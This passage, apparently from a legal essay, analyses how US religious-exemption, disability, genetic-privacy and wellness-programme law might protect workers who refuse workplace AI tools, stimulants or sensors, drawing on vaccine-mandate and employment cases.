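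Workers who got past that stage could reach a jury. Lisa Domski, a Catholic who had worked at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan for more than 30 years, lost her job after the insurer denied her an exemption. In November 2024 a federal jury awarded her nearly $12.7 million, including $10 million in punitive damages, about $1.7 million for lost pay, and the rest for non-economic harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Cross Owes $12.7 Million for Denied Vaccine Exemption* (2024). She was an IT specialist, and her lawyer said she had worked entirely from home during the pandemic and 75% of the time before it, according to Insurance Journal's *Michigan Jury Awards $12M to Woman Fired* (2024). Her employer therefore had little basis to argue that she might infect anyone.

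The verdict is a poor guide to what a worker can expect to receive. Title VII caps the combined total of punitive damages and most compensation for distress at $300,000, even for the largest employers, so the judge would probably have cut the $10 million sharply. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Cross Resolves Ex-Employee’s Vaccine Suit After Jury Award* (2025) reported that the two sides agreed in April 2025 to dismiss all of Domski's claims permanently, while Blue Cross was trying to overturn the award. Such an agreement usually means a settlement.

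### Hardship and the evidence for it

Employers often won by showing that an exemption would have caused undue hardship. The most important such case began in August 2021, when Washington's governor ordered all healthcare providers to get vaccinated. Eight firefighters at Snohomish Regional Fire and Rescue asked for religious exemptions, and the department put them on leave instead. In September 2025, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the department in *Petersen v. SRFR*.

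The department won largely because it submitted medical evidence that unvaccinated firefighters would pose significant health and safety costs even with precautions, and the firefighters submitted none in reply. The judges added that the department "could not afford to have substantial numbers of its firefighters on sick leave" (SCOTUSblog, quoted in Heidelberger, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Anti-Vax Appeals from Firefighters, Health Care Workers*). They also judged the question as of October 2021, when the department made its decision.

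The date mattered because later events made the hardship look smaller. The firefighters found work with neighbouring departments while on leave, according to First Liberty's *Snohomish Firefighters*, a campaign page supporting their case. In April 2022 the department's board voted to let them return from June, and the fire chief said, "It's a different time than it was last winter or last fall." Their lawyer, Jennifer Kennedy, called the hardship claim a sham because the department had kept the men at work safely for nearly two years before the mandate. Both statements appear in HeraldNet's *Snohomish firefighters appeal vaccine suspensions to Ninth Circuit*.

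The First Circuit ruled for the employer in two similar cases. Alexandra Melino, a nurse, lost in *Melino v. Boston Medical Center* (January 2025). Manatt's *Religious Discrimination Claim Fails Where Employer Shows Undue Hardship* recounts that one of her own exhibits hurt her case, a letter that acknowledged uncertainty about the Pfizer vaccine but reported that it prevented 95% to 100% of disease. George Rodrique, a photographer for a Boston television station, also lost, although he did not work in health care. FindLaw's *Rodrique v. Hearst Communications, Inc.* (2025) explains that his employer had cited health and safety risks in the workplace. The employer had also assumed that his belief was sincere and assessed his own situation before refusing him an exemption, so the court had to decide only whether an exemption would cause undue hardship.

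State law could decide whether an exemption was an undue hardship. Maine required health workers to get vaccinated and allowed no religious exemptions, so a hospital that granted one risked its licence. The First Circuit held in 2023 that this risk was an undue hardship as a matter of law. Massachusetts did allow religious exemptions, which is one reason Bazinet's hospital could not get her case dismissed at the start. A private company that chooses to require AI cannot rely on such a licensing risk.

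The Snohomish firefighters asked the Supreme Court to decide whether an employer must prove actual hardship or only a reasonable basis for expecting it. The justices declined on 5 October 2026, according to the docket for *Petersen v. Snohomish Regional Fire and Rescue* (2026). ReligiousLiberty.TV (2026) reported that the Third, Seventh and Eighth Circuits require actual hardship, while the First, Sixth and Ninth accept a reasonable expectation of it. That is roughly the firefighters' own account, and they had a reason to emphasize the disagreement. More rulings are likely. In October 2026, eight former firefighters from Redmond, also near Seattle, were appealing a similar defeat, according to FireRescue1's *Fired Wash. firefighters appeal ruling over COVID vaccine mandate lawsuit* (2026).

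The unanswered question could decide many cases about AI. A firm usually requires AI because it expects to save time, and it may not know for a year whether it has saved any. If a reasonable expectation of hardship is enough, the firm can rely on a forecast to refuse an exemption. If it has to prove actual hardship, it needs measurements of how its staff work with and without the tool. Either way, *Petersen* suggests that a worker who refuses AI should produce evidence, such as records showing that her output has kept pace with her colleagues'.

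### Montana's statute

Legislators gave vaccine refusers more protection than judges did. In 2023 Texas barred private employers from requiring Covid-19 vaccines and set a penalty of $50,000. Montana had gone further in 2021 with House Bill 702, which made vaccination status a protected characteristic in the Montana Human Rights Act, alongside race and religion. *Federal Court Blocks Enforcement of Montana's Vaccination Discrimination Law* (Trim, Cuttino and Zagger, 2022) called the law the first of its kind in the nation. The Montana law is the nearest existing model for a law protecting people who refuse AI.

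An employer in Montana may not refuse to hire someone, bar them from employment, or discriminate in pay or in any "term, condition, or privilege of employment" because of their vaccination status or whether they have an immunity passport, a document certifying that its holder is immune. The same rule covers shops and public services. Workers are protected whatever their reason for refusing, whether a religious objection or a dislike of needles. Employers may still recommend vaccination. Nobody may require a vaccine that regulators have authorised only for emergency use, which is close to the protection that Bridges had sought in Texas. The rest of the law applies to all vaccines, including long-established ones such as the measles vaccine, as the AMA's *Montana vaccine law would put physicians in ethical bind* pointed out.

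The exceptions mostly concern health care. Hospitals and other licensed facilities may ask employees to volunteer their vaccination status, and may treat anyone who declines to answer as unvaccinated. They may then take reasonable measures to protect patients and staff, such as requiring masks. Nursing homes and assisted-living facilities are exempt when complying with the law would violate federal health regulations or guidance. Private doctors' offices have neither exception, and the Montana Medical Association challenged the law partly for that reason. Existing vaccination rules for schools and day-care centres remain in force.

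In December 2022 a federal judge, Donald Molloy, permanently blocked the law in health-care settings. He held that the federal Americans with Disabilities Act and Occupational Safety and Health Act overrode it there, and that it denied equal protection by treating some providers differently from others. In October 2024 the Ninth Circuit reversed him in *Montana Medical Association v. Knudsen* (2024). The judges found that the challengers, who had attacked the law as a whole, had not shown a general conflict with federal law. An employer can still argue that the law conflicts in a particular case, such as when a nurse with a weak immune system needs vaccinated colleagues. Judge Margaret McKeown agreed with the result but wrote that federal law "likely preempted" the statute in some circumstances, according to Legal Newsline's *Appeals court*. The full court declined to rehear the case that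 November, so the law stayed in force.

A state law protecting people who refuse AI would therefore probably survive a similar legal challenge, even if it occasionally conflicted with federal law. The Montana statute also shows how much the exceptions matter, because legislators had to decide which workplaces could not safely do without vaccination.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Workers who refuse a vaccine have a stronger moral claim than those who refuse a software tool, because a vaccine cannot be removed from the body, while an engineer can close a coding assistant at the end of the day. That stronger claim made little difference to Bridges in court, however, and if Texas judges would not protect her from an injection, they are unlikely to protect an engineer from a chatbot. The vaccine cases are a much closer precedent for a worker who refuses a stimulant or an implant than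 they were for Maus or Durman, because the bodily objection applies in full to cognitive augmentation.

Workers who refuse AI usually pose less risk to other people than workers who refused vaccines, which strengthens their case. Employers defended vaccine mandates mainly by arguing that an unvaccinated worker could infect patients and colleagues or leave a shift short-staffed. An accountant who prepares a report without AI endangers nobody. Some software does catch dangerous mistakes, such as a system that warns a pharmacist that two drugs interact. In most offices, though, an employer would have to rely on cost alone, and judges may be less willing to defer to a company's estimate of its savings than to medical evidence in a pandemic.

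The difference that most favours the employer is that using AI may be the work itself. Vaccination was a condition of doing a job but didn't change the job. Domski could do the same IT work from home whether or not she was vaccinated, and David Petersen, one of the Snohomish firefighters, returned to the same position after his leave. If an engineer's job is now to direct several coding assistants and check what they produce, an engineer who refuses to use them is refusing most of the job. Hughes's comparison of a vaccine mandate to an earlier start time may have understated the mandate's demands on workers, but it fits a change of software fairly well.

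Hardship also changes over time. Snohomish could take its firefighters back within a year because the pandemic had eased, but the hardship of exempting an engineer from AI is likely to grow, which would favour the employer. She therefore probably has a better chance of an exemption now than she will in two years.

Compromise is easier with AI than with vaccines. A person is either vaccinated or not, but an engineer can write one part of a program by hand and use an assistant for another, or let a colleague run the assistant. An employer that refuses every such arrangement will find it harder to claim that it had no reasonable alternative.

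The same flexibility makes Montana's approach harder to copy for AI. Vaccination status changes little from day to day, and an employer who punishes someone for it can rarely point to anything else that the refusal changed. A worker decides whether to use AI many times a day, and those decisions affect how much she produces. If a state made it illegal to dismiss someone for not using AI, an employer could still dismiss her for producing less than her colleagues. A statute modelled on Montana's would protect workers who can keep up without AI, but would do little for the others unless it also limited the targets employers could set.

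## Disability law: being "regarded as" impaired and declining help

Workers who refused vaccines and claimed that their employers regarded them as disabled usually lost, but people who decline AI or cognitive augmentation could try a similar argument. An employer used to assisted staff may come to see an unassisted worker as deficient, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 protects people whom employers wrongly see as impaired. The defence is weak because the Act covers disorders, not ordinary ability. The Act gives refusers more protection when an employer wants to take readings from their bodies, or when a disability prevents them from using a tool.

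### What the Act counts as a disability

The *Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, As Amended*, like Title VII, applies to employers with at least 15 employees. Under the Act, a person has a disability if she has a physical or mental impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, such as seeing, reading or concentrating. She also qualifies if she has a record of such an impairment, or if her employer regards her as having one. The "regarded as" rule protects a healthy man whose manager fires him because the manager mistakenly believes he has epilepsy.

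The Supreme Court read that rule narrowly in 1999. Karen Sutton and Kimberly Hinton, twin sisters with severe short sight that lenses corrected to 20/20, applied to fly for United Air Lines. Quimbee's *Sutton v. United Air Lines, Inc* explains that United required its global pilots to have uncorrected vision of at least 20/100, and theirs was 20/200 at best. The Court held that judges must assess people with their lenses in, so the sisters were not disabled. It also held that United did not regard them as disabled, because the airline had ruled them out of only one kind of job and other pilot jobs remained open to them. According to the text at LSU Law, the Court added that employers may prefer some physical attributes to others if those attributes are not substantially limiting impairments.

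Congress rejected this reading in 2008. Courts now ignore the benefits of medication, hearing aids and assistive technology when they decide whether someone is disabled, though they still take ordinary glasses into account. Under the "regarded as" rule, a worker has to show only that the employer acted against her because of an actual or perceived impairment, whether or not anyone thought it limited her. Sutton and Hinton would have a good case today, because United turned them down for their eyesight and employers must now show that a test of uncorrected vision is job-related and consistent with business necessity.

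Congress also excluded impairments that are both minor and transitory, meaning that they last six months or less. And an employer need not accommodate someone who counts as disabled only because the employer regards her as such. Corada's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630*, which reproduces guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), says Congress was responding to courts that had ordered accommodations for such people. This is a serious gap for anyone who objects to an AI-use mandate, because an exemption from the mandate is an accommodation. At best, the "regarded as" rule stops an employer from firing a worker over a condition it thinks she has.

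### Fear of a future illness

An employer may want its staff augmented to prevent future problems, such as a tired crane operator losing concentration. Appeals courts have held that the Act does not cover an employer's fears about a worker's future health.

Kimberly Lowe, a massage therapist in Tampa, planned to visit her sister in Ghana in October 2014. Three nearby countries had an Ebola epidemic, but Ghana had no outbreak that year. Three days before the trip, one of the owners of the business told her he would fire her if she went, because she might "bring it home to Tampa and infect everyone". She refused to cancel, and he fired her immediately. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued on her behalf and lost in the Eleventh Circuit in *EEOC v. STME, LLC* (2019). The court held that an employer regards someone as impaired only if it believes she has the impairment now, and this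 owner knew Lowe was healthy. It added that an employer may fire someone even for "a reason based on erroneous facts", as long as the reason is not discriminatory. Judge Adalberto Jordan agreed with the result but wrote that the alleged facts showed the kind of stereotyping the Americans with Disabilities Act was meant to prevent.

Ronald Shell's case is closer to augmentation. He had worked at a Chicago rail yard for 33 years, some of them as a crane operator, when the railway BNSF took over the yard's operations and invited the staff to reapply. Shell said his health was very good, but his body-mass index was 47.5, and BNSF did not hire anyone at 40 or above for jobs around heavy equipment. It feared they might develop sleep apnoea, diabetes or heart disease and collapse while working. BNSF offered to reconsider him if he lost at least 10% of his weight and kept it off for six months.

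In *Ronald Shell v. Burlington Northern Santa Fe Railway Company* (2019), the Seventh Circuit ruled for BNSF. The court reasoned that "having" an impairment means currently having it, and noted that every other appeals court to face the question had agreed. The Commission cited an example from its own manual, in which an applicant loses a job offer because a genetic profile shows a raised risk of colon cancer. The court found the example inconsistent with the Act, although a separate statute on genetic information now covers that applicant.

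In *Shell*, BNSF told a capable worker to change his body if he wanted the job, and the "regarded as" rule did not protect him. A railway that told crane operators to take a stimulant because their attention might one day lapse could cite *Shell* in its defence.

### Rules that apply to everyone

Roman Sharikov, a support specialist whom the medical-equipment company Philips had transferred from Moscow to New York State, refused to comply with the company's vaccine mandate in 2021. He argued that Philips was treating him as though he had an impaired immune system, and he did not ask for a religious or medical exemption. Philips fired him in February 2022 and, by his account, recorded his departure as a voluntary resignation. He then failed to get unemployment benefits.

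The Second Circuit ruled against Sharikov in *Sharikov v. Philips Medical Systems MR, Inc.* (2024). The judges wrote that an employee whom an employer perceives as disabled "must be perceived as different from most people in the general population", but Philips had required all its staff to be vaccinated. They feared that a ruling for Sharikov would let workers challenge many ordinary safety policies by claiming that the employer regarded its whole workforce as disabled. His retaliation claim also failed, because Philips had announced the mandate and its deadline before he first complained. In March 2025 the court applied the decision to another worker, who had opposed a Covid-19 policy at the hospital system NYU Langone.

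Most AI-use mandates apply to a whole company or department, so an employer can use *Sharikov* against nearly any claim that a mandate treats a worker as impaired. The decision protects an employer less if it singles somebody out. Suppose a manager suspects that a 62-year-old accountant has early dementia, requires only him to use an AI note-taker, and later fires him because of that suspicion. The accountant would have a strong claim even if his memory were perfect, but he still could not demand to work without the note-taker.

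### Ordinary ability is not an impairment

Under the Commission's guidance, as Corada reproduces it, eye colour and left-handedness are not impairments, and neither are height, weight or muscle tone within the normal range, unless they result from a physiological disorder. By the same reasoning, an ordinary attention span should not be an impairment.

Suppose a contract analyst reviews 30 agreements a day without help, while colleagues who use AI or take stimulants review 50. Her manager dismisses her for being too slow. He does not think she has a disorder, so he does not regard her as disabled. She also cannot sue because a colleague with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) got a lower target, since the Act bars claims that an employer discriminated against someone for not having a disability.

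A defender of the analyst could reply that what counts as normal changes. Dyslexia is a disability in a society where almost every job involves reading, but it would hardly limit anyone if few people read. If most people someday work with an implant or a constant AI assistant, a person without one may seem as limited as a dyslexic person does now. The comparison with "most people in the general population" in *Sharikov*, which comes from the Commission's regulations, seems to allow this argument.

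A problem with this argument is that the relevant population is the whole country, not the analyst's office. Even if all her colleagues use AI every day, nearly half of American employees rarely or never use it at work, and far fewer people take stimulants to work faster.

The more serious problem is that the comparison measures how much an impairment limits someone, so it matters only once there is an impairment. An adult who cannot read because nobody taught him is as far from the norm as an adult with severe dyslexia, but he has no disorder. The analyst who declined a drug is in the same position. Shell's body-mass index was far outside the normal range, but the Seventh Circuit would not treat his obesity as an impairment without evidence that a physiological disorder had caused it. The comparison also fits poorly with the "regarded as" rule, which since 2008 has applied whether or not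 the employer thinks the impairment limits the worker. Corada quotes a Senate statement that the degree of limitation is "irrelevant" to that rule. The sentence in *Sharikov* is therefore a weak basis for a new kind of claim.

Doctors could still change the norm. In 2013 American psychiatrists reduced the number of symptoms an adult needs for a diagnosis of ADHD from six to five, so some distractibility that had counted as ordinary became a disorder. If doctors ever classed unaided attention as a disorder, the analyst might regret the change, because her employer would then have to offer her an accommodation, and the obvious one would be the assistant or the drug she had refused.

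### Declining an aid

Another section of the Act, *Construction* (2021), provides that nothing in the Act requires a person with a disability to accept an aid, service or accommodation "which such individual chooses not to accept". A deaf worker can turn down a hearing aid, and a worker with ADHD can turn down medication or an AI assistant that organises his day.

Under the Commission's regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, a worker who rejects an aid and therefore cannot perform the essential functions of her job is no longer "qualified". The Act's ban on discrimination protects only qualified people, so the employer may dismiss her.

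The provision prevents an employer from claiming that the Act itself obliges a worker to accept an aid, but it does not stop the employer from requiring all staff to use a tool for business reasons. It applies only to people with disabilities, so a healthy analyst cannot rely on it.

Much therefore depends on what the essential functions are. Courts must consider the employer's judgment, and a job description written before the employer advertises the post counts as evidence. A company could add "works with AI assistants" to its job descriptions and then argue that anyone who declines the assistant is refusing an essential function. The worker's best answer is that the assistant is a method, and that the function is drafting contracts or settling claims. If she drafts well without it, she remains qualified. If a court accepts the company's description, she probably loses, because, as Corada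 notes, employers do not have to restructure essential functions to suit a worker. The company might also define the function by quantity. Employers do not have to lower a genuine production standard as an accommodation, so a firm that sets a target only assisted workers can meet may not need to mention AI.

### Sensors as medical examinations

The Act's limit on medical examinations helps people who refuse monitoring or wearable devices, whether or not they have a disability. An employer may not require a current employee to have a medical examination, or ask about disabilities, unless doing so is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The EEOC's *Using Wearable Technologies Under Federal Employment Discrimination Laws* (2024) applies this limit to sensors and warns that blood-pressure monitors, eye trackers and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical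 activity, may be medical examinations.

According to the National Law Review, the Commission weighs several factors, including whether the test measures an employee's performance, is normally given in a medical setting or uses medical equipment. A headband that takes EEG readings to detect fatigue comes close to a hospital test. A camera that tracks a driver's eyelids is harder to classify. The limit probably does not cover software that counts keystrokes, because it records work rather than the state of the body.

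A few exceptions allow employers to examine staff when a federal safety law requires it, to examine some employees in public-safety jobs, such as firefighters, and to offer examinations as part of a voluntary health programme. Employers must keep whatever they learn in separate, confidential medical files.

The Commission published its fact sheet on wearables in December 2024 and removed it within about two months, after Andrea Lucas became acting chair, according to Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025). Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) also lists it as withdrawn. Workers can still sue under the limit because it is in the statute, but they can no longer cite current guidance that applies it to sensors.

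One court has also described the limit more narrowly than the Commission did. In 2024 the Second Circuit rejected a complaint from an employee of the drug company Alexion who had to disclose her vaccination status and test results. It reasoned that she was neither disabled nor regarded as disabled, and that the company had never asked whether she was. If courts applied the same reasoning to examinations, healthy workers would lose most of this protection. That would be hard to reconcile with the text, which bars employers from requiring a medical examination of "an employee" without specifying that the employee be disabled.

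### Marco's watch

The Commission's fact sheet described an invented employee, Marco, whose employer orders him to wear a watch that collects his vital signs, gait data and other medical information. The Commission concluded that the order fails the test for a voluntary programme and may be a medical examination. Suppose Marco also drives a forklift and has severe sleep apnoea, which makes him drowsy, and the watch buzzes when his pulse suggests that he is about to doze.

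If the company offers Marco the watch as an accommodation, he may decline it. If treatment at home keeps him alert, he can do his job, and the company cannot call him unqualified for turning the watch down. But if he has fallen asleep twice at the controls, and nothing else he will accept keeps him awake, the company may dismiss him. The case is harder if two extra breaks a shift would work as well as the watch. Employers may usually choose among accommodations that work, so the company could insist on the watch. Marco's best reply is that collecting his medical data all day is not a reasonable accommodation when extra breaks would work.

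If the company ordered every driver to wear the watch, the limit on medical examinations would protect Marco's colleague, who sleeps well and has no disability. Marco's two lapses give the company a reason to examine him, but not her. She could refuse the watch and, on the Commission's reading, challenge her dismissal without claiming to be disabled. She might still lose, because some courts have allowed examinations of a whole group of employees in dangerous jobs.

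The company could avoid the dispute by dropping the watch and recording how often each forklift drifts out of its lane. Because that data describes the driving and not the driver's body, the company could use it to take either driver off the forklifts.

### When a disability is the reason for refusing

Workers have a stronger claim when an AI tool doesn't work for them because of a disability. Many blind people use a screen reader, which is software that speaks the text on the screen or sends it to a braille display. Suppose an insurer requires its claims adjusters to use a chatbot whose buttons have no labels, so a blind adjuster hears only "button" for each one. She has an actual disability, which entitles her to an accommodation. The Act's list of possible accommodations includes modified equipment, policies and training materials. The insurer could repair the chatbot, buy one that works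 with her screen reader, or excuse her from the rule, since changing a workplace policy is a form of accommodation under the Commission's guidance, as reproduced by Corada.

Her employer can choose among these. Unlike Erin Maus, who objected to using AI at all, she would lose her reason for refusing if the insurer supplied a chatbot she could use. Disability law entitles her to a usable tool, and to an exemption only if nobody can provide one. Another worker might need the exemption itself, for example if she has a history of psychosis and her psychiatrist has advised her to avoid chatbots, since redesigning the chatbot would not satisfy that advice.

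The employer can refuse an exemption that would cause undue hardship, which the Act defines as "significant difficulty or expense" in light of the employer's size, resources and type of business. This test was much harder for employers to meet than the one for religious exemptions until *Groff* brought the two closer. Under either test, a large employer would struggle to show that excusing one worker caused undue hardship.

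The Act also restricts indirect pressure through performance reviews and promotion criteria. An employer may not use selection criteria that screen out a person because of a disability unless they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. If a firm promotes only people who use AI regularly, and its tools do not work with a screen reader, a blind candidate can challenge the criterion. The Commission's 2022 guidance on AI and the Act addressed the related problem of software that wrongly screens out disabled people, but by 2026 the link to it no longer worked, according to the National Law Review.

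As with religion, the worker usually has to come forward, because employers only have to accommodate limitations they know about. The blind adjuster's colleagues probably know that she uses a screen reader, but the worker with a history of psychosis may have told nobody at work. If she avoids the chatbot without explaining why, to keep her history private, she has no accommodation to rely on.

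## Genetic testing and wellness programmes

A worker who wants a religious or disability exemption from AI has to explain why to her employer. Under US federal law, however, an employer may not ask for a genetic test, so a worker can refuse one without giving a reason. The main exception is for wellness programmes, which reward employees for health information or charge those who withhold it. In lawsuits over these programmes, American courts have had to consider how much money a worker can lose by refusing before the choice is no longer voluntary.

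### The railway's blood tests

The best-known case of genetic testing at work involved the railway Burlington Northern Santa Fe (BNSF). Some of its employees had reported carpal tunnel syndrome, a painful nerve condition of the wrist, as a work injury. BNSF required them to have a medical examination that included a blood test. According to EEOC (2001), it did not tell them that a laboratory would check the blood for a missing stretch of chromosome 17, which may cause the syndrome in rare cases. A positive result might have helped BNSF argue that the job had not caused the injury.

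Gary Avary, a track worker for the BNSF railway in Nebraska, refused to give blood after his wife, a nurse, found out it was for a genetic test. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission told a federal court in February 2001 that BNSF had threatened at least one worker with dismissal for refusing. Ida Castro, who chaired the Commission, said employees had to choose between "potentially losing their jobs or revealing their genetic makeup". Two months later BNSF admitted testing some employees and accepted a court order that barred it from requiring blood for genetic tests, using the results it already had, or retaliating against anyone who had opposed the testing.

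In May 2002 BNSF agreed to pay up to $2.2 million, an average of up to about $61,000 each, to 36 employees whom it had genetically tested or tried to test (EEOC, 2002). The railway denied breaking the law. It said it had never used the test to screen healthy workers, and the Commission had found no evidence that it had. The Commission argued that collecting an employee's DNA could itself violate the Americans with Disabilities Act as an unlawful medical examination. It also argued that the Act's "regarded as" rule protected people with a genetic risk. That argument would be hard to win today because appeals courts have since held that the rule does not cover future illness.

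### What the 2008 Act forbids

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, codified in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code (2022), covers the same private employers as Title VII. They may not use genetic information in hiring, firing, pay or classification, or to treat employees differently in any other way. They also may not "request, require, or purchase" the information, so an employer breaks the law by asking even if it does nothing with the answer.

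Genetic information includes the results of genetic tests on an employee or her relatives as distant as the fourth degree, such as a first cousin once removed. It also includes any illness in the family, which matters more in practice because employers are more likely to ask about a parent's heart attack than to order a DNA test. The Act also covers some choices, such as seeing a genetic counsellor or joining a research study that involves genetic testing. It does not cover a disease the employee already has, even one with a genetic cause, so disability law applies once she becomes ill.

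The second ban has six exceptions. A manager may learn by accident that an employee's relative is ill, or read about it in a newspaper. An employer may ask about a family member's health when an employee requests leave to care for that person. It may check workers for genetic damage from toxic substances, as long as it sees only aggregate results. A forensic laboratory may keep its own staff's DNA profiles to detect contaminated samples. The last exception allows health services, including wellness programmes, that employees accept voluntarily and in writing. Under every exception, the employer still may not use what it learns against anyone.

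The retaliation clause protects people who oppose a practice that the Act forbids, file a complaint or testify. An archived EEOC fact sheet gives the example of an employer that transfers an employee to punish her for complaining that it tried to get genetic information during a fitness-for-duty examination. The clause does not mention refusal, but this makes little difference because an employer that fires someone for refusing a genetic test has required the test, which is already illegal.

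Workers who win can recover lost pay, plus other damages subject to Title VII's cap of up to $300,000. Workers cannot sue over disparate impact, for example when a neutral rule excludes more people with a certain gene. Congress provided for a commission to reconsider the bar on disparate impact claims from 2014.

### Why Congress acted early

The Act's sponsors called it the first civil rights act of the 21st century, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)*. But the only workplace Congress named in its findings was the Lawrence Berkeley laboratory in California, whose employees had won a court ruling in 1998 over pre-employment screening.

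Congress's other reasons for restricting employers were mostly historical. Indiana passed a law in 1907 to sterilise people with supposed genetic defects, and most states eventually did the same. In the early 1970s some states required African Americans to undergo screening for sickle cell anaemia, which led to discrimination and unnecessary fear. Congress also wanted to encourage people to take genetic tests with their own doctors, because legislators worried that people would avoid helpful tests if an employer might see the results.

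### The warehouse swabs

The leading case under the Act began in 2012, when someone started defecating in a Georgia warehouse where Atlas Logistics stored groceries. At least once, the company had to throw out stock. Its loss-prevention manager compared work schedules with the times of the incidents and listed suspects, including Jack Lowe and Dennis Reynolds. Both men gave cheek swabs, and neither man's DNA matched. They complained to the Commission, which dismissed their complaints within a month, and then they sued.

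Atlas argued that the Act covered only tests for disease risk, and that its own test could only identify someone. In *Lowe v. Atlas Logistics Group Retail Services (Atlanta), LLC* (2015), Judge Amy Totenberg of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia ruled for the two men. The Act's definition of a genetic test includes an analysis that detects genotypes, and Atlas's own expert had acknowledged that its test did so. Totenberg added that the exception for forensic laboratories would be pointless if the Act covered only medical tests. Congress had also left out a narrower definition that the FBI suggested.

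Lowe and Reynolds said that Atlas had coerced them, and Atlas said that they had volunteered. Totenberg did not need to decide who was right, because Atlas had broken the law by asking. A ban on asking therefore protects people who are too worried about their jobs to use a right to refuse. In June 2015 a jury awarded the men $2.2 million, but the Act capped what they could collect at $600,000 between them.

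Few workers have used the Act. The Commission received 333 complaints that cited it in fiscal year 2014, compared with 25,369 about disability (Insurance Journal, 2015). The number stayed between 206 and 238 a year from 2016 to 2019, then jumped to 440 in 2020, according to the EEOC's *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021). Law360 reported that 2020 was a record and that lawyers suspected the cause was the pandemic, which had led to more discussion of health at work. The Act still featured in only 0.65% of all complaints that year. Perhaps the law deters employers, or few of them ever wanted genetic information. The complaints do not show how many employers test in secret, as BNSF did.

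### What "voluntary" means

A typical wellness programme offers employees cheaper health insurance if they have their blood pressure, weight and cholesterol measured and answer questions about their health. Little of this is genetic information, so the Americans with Disabilities Act usually governs it. That Act allows medical examinations as part of a health programme if they are voluntary. The exception in the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act also uses the word "voluntary", and neither statute defines it.

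Health-insurance law is less strict. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 lets employers reward staff who meet a health target with up to 30% of the cost of their insurance, or 50% for programmes to reduce smoking, according to SHRM's *EEOC Proposes—Then Suspends—Regulations on Wellness Program Incentives*. It sets no limit on rewards for programmes that only ask people to take part. The Commission had held since 2000 that employers could not reward staff for disclosing medical information. It began suing over wellness programmes in August 2014, and in one case argued that a programme could comply fully with the Affordable Care Act and still break disability law, according to Fisher Phillips' *Second Time's a Charm*.

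Orion Energy Systems, a Wisconsin lighting company, was one of the first employers the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) sued over a wellness programme. Orion paid the entire insurance premium of employees who completed a health risk assessment. Wendy Schobert declined in 2009 and had to pay the full premium of $413.43 a month herself. She also questioned whether the assessment was confidential, and Orion soon fired her. In *EEOC v. Orion Energy Systems* (2016), a federal judge held that the programme was voluntary, because even a strong incentive left Schobert a choice. He left it to a jury to decide whether Orion had fired her for objecting, and Orion settled the case for $100,000 in 2017.

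By then the Commission had changed its position. In May 2016 it issued rules that treated a programme as voluntary if the reward or penalty was no more than 30% of the cost of insuring the employee alone. Employers could add another 30% for information about a spouse's health. They could offer nothing for genetic test results or family medical history, according to SHRM's *EEOC Issues Final Rules on Employer Wellness Programs*.

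AARP, an organisation for older Americans, sued. In *AARP v. United States Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2017), Judge John Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the Commission had not justified the rules. He noted that "voluntary" could mean either "free from coercion" or "without valuable consideration", the second of which would rule out any payment. The Commission could choose the first meaning, but it had to explain why coercion began at 30%. It had borrowed the figure from insurance law, which does not require wellness programmes to be voluntary, and had not considered how the penalty would affect people with low incomes. Several commenters had told the Commission that 30% came to about $1,800 a year, roughly two months' rent, and would double what most employees paid for insurance.

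Bates initially left the rules in force because employers had already designed their 2017 health plans around them, and the Commission later revoked the limits. In January 2021 it proposed allowing only a "de minimis" reward for programmes that just ask people to take part, according to Groom Law Group's *EEOC Releases Much Anticipated Proposed ADA and GINA Wellness Rules*. HR Policy Association gave a water bottle or a modest gift card as examples. The Commission then withdrew the proposal because the Biden administration had frozen new regulations on its first day, as Thomson Reuters' *EEOC Withdraws Proposed Regulations Addressing ADA and GINA Wellness Program Incentives* explains.

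Two later lawsuits did not resolve the question either. Yale University charged some unionised employees $25 a week, or $1,300 a year, if they or their spouses declined medical tests such as mammograms, colonoscopies and diabetes screening. The employees sued in *Kwesell v. Yale*, and in November 2022 a judge approved a settlement in which Yale agreed to pay $1.29 million and drop the fee for four years (AARP, 2022). The payment averaged about $215 for each of more than 6,000 workers before the lawyers' share, although some received up to $1,300. Yale said it had designed the programme with its unions and had settled to avoid an expensive lawsuit.

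The City of Chicago charged its employees $50 a month for each person who declined its wellness programme, and James Burris and his wife declined and paid. In *Burris v. City of Chicago* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois rejected his claim under the genetic statute. Burris had admitted that, as far as he knew, the city had never asked either of them for genetic information. A co-worker who took part also lost, because he could not show that his wife had disclosed any. The judge therefore did not decide whether taking part was voluntary when declining cost $50 a month. Her ruling is a weak precedent because the employees' lawyers never responded to the city's arguments.

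The current rule depends on the type of information the employer wants. An employer may not penalise workers for declining to give genetic information. It may pay staff to fill in a health questionnaire that includes family history only if it makes clear that they will get the money whether or not they answer those questions. For other medical information, a programme has to be voluntary, but the Commission sets no figure above which a fee makes it involuntary. A worker who objects to a fee must therefore persuade a judge that it is coercive, and *Orion* suggests that this will be difficult with some judges.

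### The Illinois experiment

Employers justify these fees by saying that wellness programmes make staff healthier and cheaper to insure. Damon Jones, David Molitor and Julian Reif tested that claim at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. In 2016 they recruited nearly 5,000 employees and invited about 3,300 of them, chosen at random, to join a programme of health screening, an online questionnaire and activities such as weight-management classes. The rest were a control group and could not join.

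*What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (2019) found that after more than two years the programme had increased the number of people who had a health screening, but had no detectable effect on medical spending, exercise, productivity or how healthy people said they were. The results were precise enough to rule out 84% of earlier estimates of how much such programmes reduce medical spending and absence. The same year, Zirui Song and Katherine Baicker published a randomised trial of a programme at a US warehouse retailer with about 33,000 employees. After 18 months, they also found no effect on medical spending, absence or job performance, although staff reported exercising more.

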